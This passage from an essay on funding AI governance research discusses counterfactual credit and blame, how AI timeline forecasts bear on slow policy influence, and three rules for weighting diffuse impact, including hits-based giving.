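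A better reply is that blame depends on the counterfactual, p₀, just as credit does. The US government would probably have restricted chip sales to China without help from AI governance researchers. If so, the researchers bear little responsibility for the arms race and can't claim much credit for the controls. European legislators were going to pass an AI Act anyway, so the fair comparison is with an Act written without the researchers' help, not with no Act. There is also no clear example of a bill that the scaling policies delayed.

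The executive order is harder to defend in this way, because people concerned about advanced AI did influence its contents and it became a partisan target. But President Trump's voluntary accord with AI companies in September 2026 suggests that Republican hostility to AI safety measures was not permanent. Habryka's list gives good reasons to doubt that the influence was beneficial, but weaker reasons to believe that it did more harm than good.

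The same dispute arises over the AI companies. Some people trace the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to early concern about AI risk, and conclude that the movement has done net harm by speeding up AI. Its defenders reply that anyone who blames the movement for the companies should also credit it with the wider effort to prevent a catastrophe.

Uncertainty about b(t) can cancel the value of even very successful research. A funder might think an idea has a 60 percent chance of doing 100 units of good and a 40 percent chance of doing 150 units of harm, which gives it an expected value of 60 − 60 = 0. To revise that estimate, she would need better evidence about whether the policy works, since better evidence that officials had adopted the idea would leave the expected value at zero.

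### Short and long forecasts of AI progress

If the most important decisions about AI are only a few years away, an idea that takes ten years to spread will arrive too late. Forecasts made in 2026 differ widely on how much time is left.

In May, Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human involvement at about 30 percent by 2027 and roughly 60 percent by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...*. The following month, the Forecasting Research Institute published much later dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Its median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 among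 experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction.

Part of the gap exists because the questions differ. The institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly not physical, and a system could build its successor well before it met that standard. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Clark helps run a company whose value depends partly on people expecting rapid progress.

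The idea of governing AI through compute took about five and a half years to get from Hwang's paper to Biden's order. An idea published in early 2027 that spread equally fast would appear in an official rule in mid-2032. If Clark's forecast is right, many of the most important decisions would probably come before then, and the research would be worth little. If the institute's forecast is right, the idea would have about fifteen years to do some good.

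The delays can shorten, however. In 2023 governments took up ideas within months because specialists had already worked on them. So someone who expects rapid progress still has reason to value slow work from the past, including the training of people who now advise governments, even if she would not fund more of it.

Speeding up adoption, by contrast, matters more when the crucial decision is expected soon. In the earlier illustration, research moved adoption from year 5 to year 3, which helps only if the decision falls in year 3 or 4. The chance of that is 33 percent if the decision is equally likely to fall in any of the next 6 years, but 8 percent if it is equally likely to fall in any of the next 25. Short forecasts therefore favour speeding up ideas that officials are already close to adopting. Long forecasts favour ideas that nobody else would have had, and changes that are hard to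 undo, because a two-year head start will probably not matter by 2050.

Forecasts of transformative AI also limit how much a funder can conclude from the referendums. Freitas-Groff warned that such AI could make a policy irrelevant while it is still in force. If AI transforms government in 2029, a law passed in 2026 has three years to do good, however likely it was to survive for a century. A funder who expects this could reasonably go back to counting only a few years of benefit.

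### Three approaches to weighting

Funders rarely have the information to fill in the whole formula, so they need a simpler rule for deciding how much slow influence counts.

A cautious funder might **count only decisions she can trace to a particular piece of research**. This protects her against organisations that exaggerate their influence. But it favours work that leaves records, and conceptual use leaves few. OpenAI's 2018 measurement of training runs would have scored nothing for years, while a brief that fixed one clause of a bill would have scored immediately. The rule can also overvalue the brief, since committee staff might soon have noticed the mistake themselves.

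A less strict funder might **count diffuse influence at a discount**, giving influence she can't trace a fraction of its claimed value. This avoids treating missing evidence as evidence of no effect. But a single discount has to cover several unrelated doubts. Suppose two papers each promote an idea that would do 100 units of good. There is a 90 percent chance that the first influenced officials, but only a 5 percent chance that they would have missed the idea without it. There is only a 20 percent chance that the second influenced them, but if it did, there is an 80 percent chance that they would have missed the idea without it.

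| | Chance of influence | Chance that nobody else would have supplied the idea | Expected value | Value at a flat discount of 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First paper | 90% | 5% | 4.5 | 20 |
| Second paper | 20% | 80% | 16 | 20 |

The flat discount overvalues both papers and hides that the second is worth more than three times as much as the first. A discount also can't account for doubt about whether an idea is good, because it can make a positive number smaller but never negative.

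**Funding rare, large successes.** Holden Karnofsky called this approach "hits-based giving" in an essay for Open Philanthropy. He was willing to back work that was more than 90 percent likely to fail if its expected value was high enough, and he suspected that a small number of enormous successes account for much of what philanthropy achieves. He would consider a grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths as promising as one with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000, because both have the same expected value. At an event the following year, he said this was in some ways the opposite of the approach at GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded, which recommends charities whose results it has checked (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

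This rule suits agenda-setting research better than either of the others, because most papers influence nobody but a few may influence many governments. Karnofsky's examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research that led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early research on the contraceptive pill. He also cites conservative donors' long campaign to change the American legal profession, part of the same movement that sent federal judges on economics courses.

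His examples are all successes, though, so they show that a rare hit can make up for many failures but not how many failures there were. The approach is also hard to test. A funder who expects nine grants in ten to fail can learn very little from a long run of failures about whether she is choosing badly. A funder of slow influence may also never find out which paper was the hit, whereas an investor eventually learns which companies made money.

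Karnofsky was also reluctant to put too much weight on avoiding conflicts of interest and intellectual bubbles, because the best ideas may at first appeal only to a small group of like-minded people. He did recommend disclosing personal connections and seeking out the best counterarguments. Still, a small group that agrees about AI risk is badly placed to notice when one of its own ideas is harmful.

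The comparison with investment is weakest on harm. An investor who backs a bad company usually loses only what she put in, but a bad law can do the public far more damage than the amount of the grant that led to it. If 20 grants cost 1 unit each and one of them does 100 units of good, the funder comes out 80 ahead. If another leads to a policy that does 100 units of harm, the total falls to −20. Karnofsky said his examples illustrated the size of an effect, not whether it was good, and he advised funders to consider the worst plausible outcome of a grant as well as the best. A funder of research meant to influence laws has to consider both before she pays, because a law can stay in force long after her grant ends.
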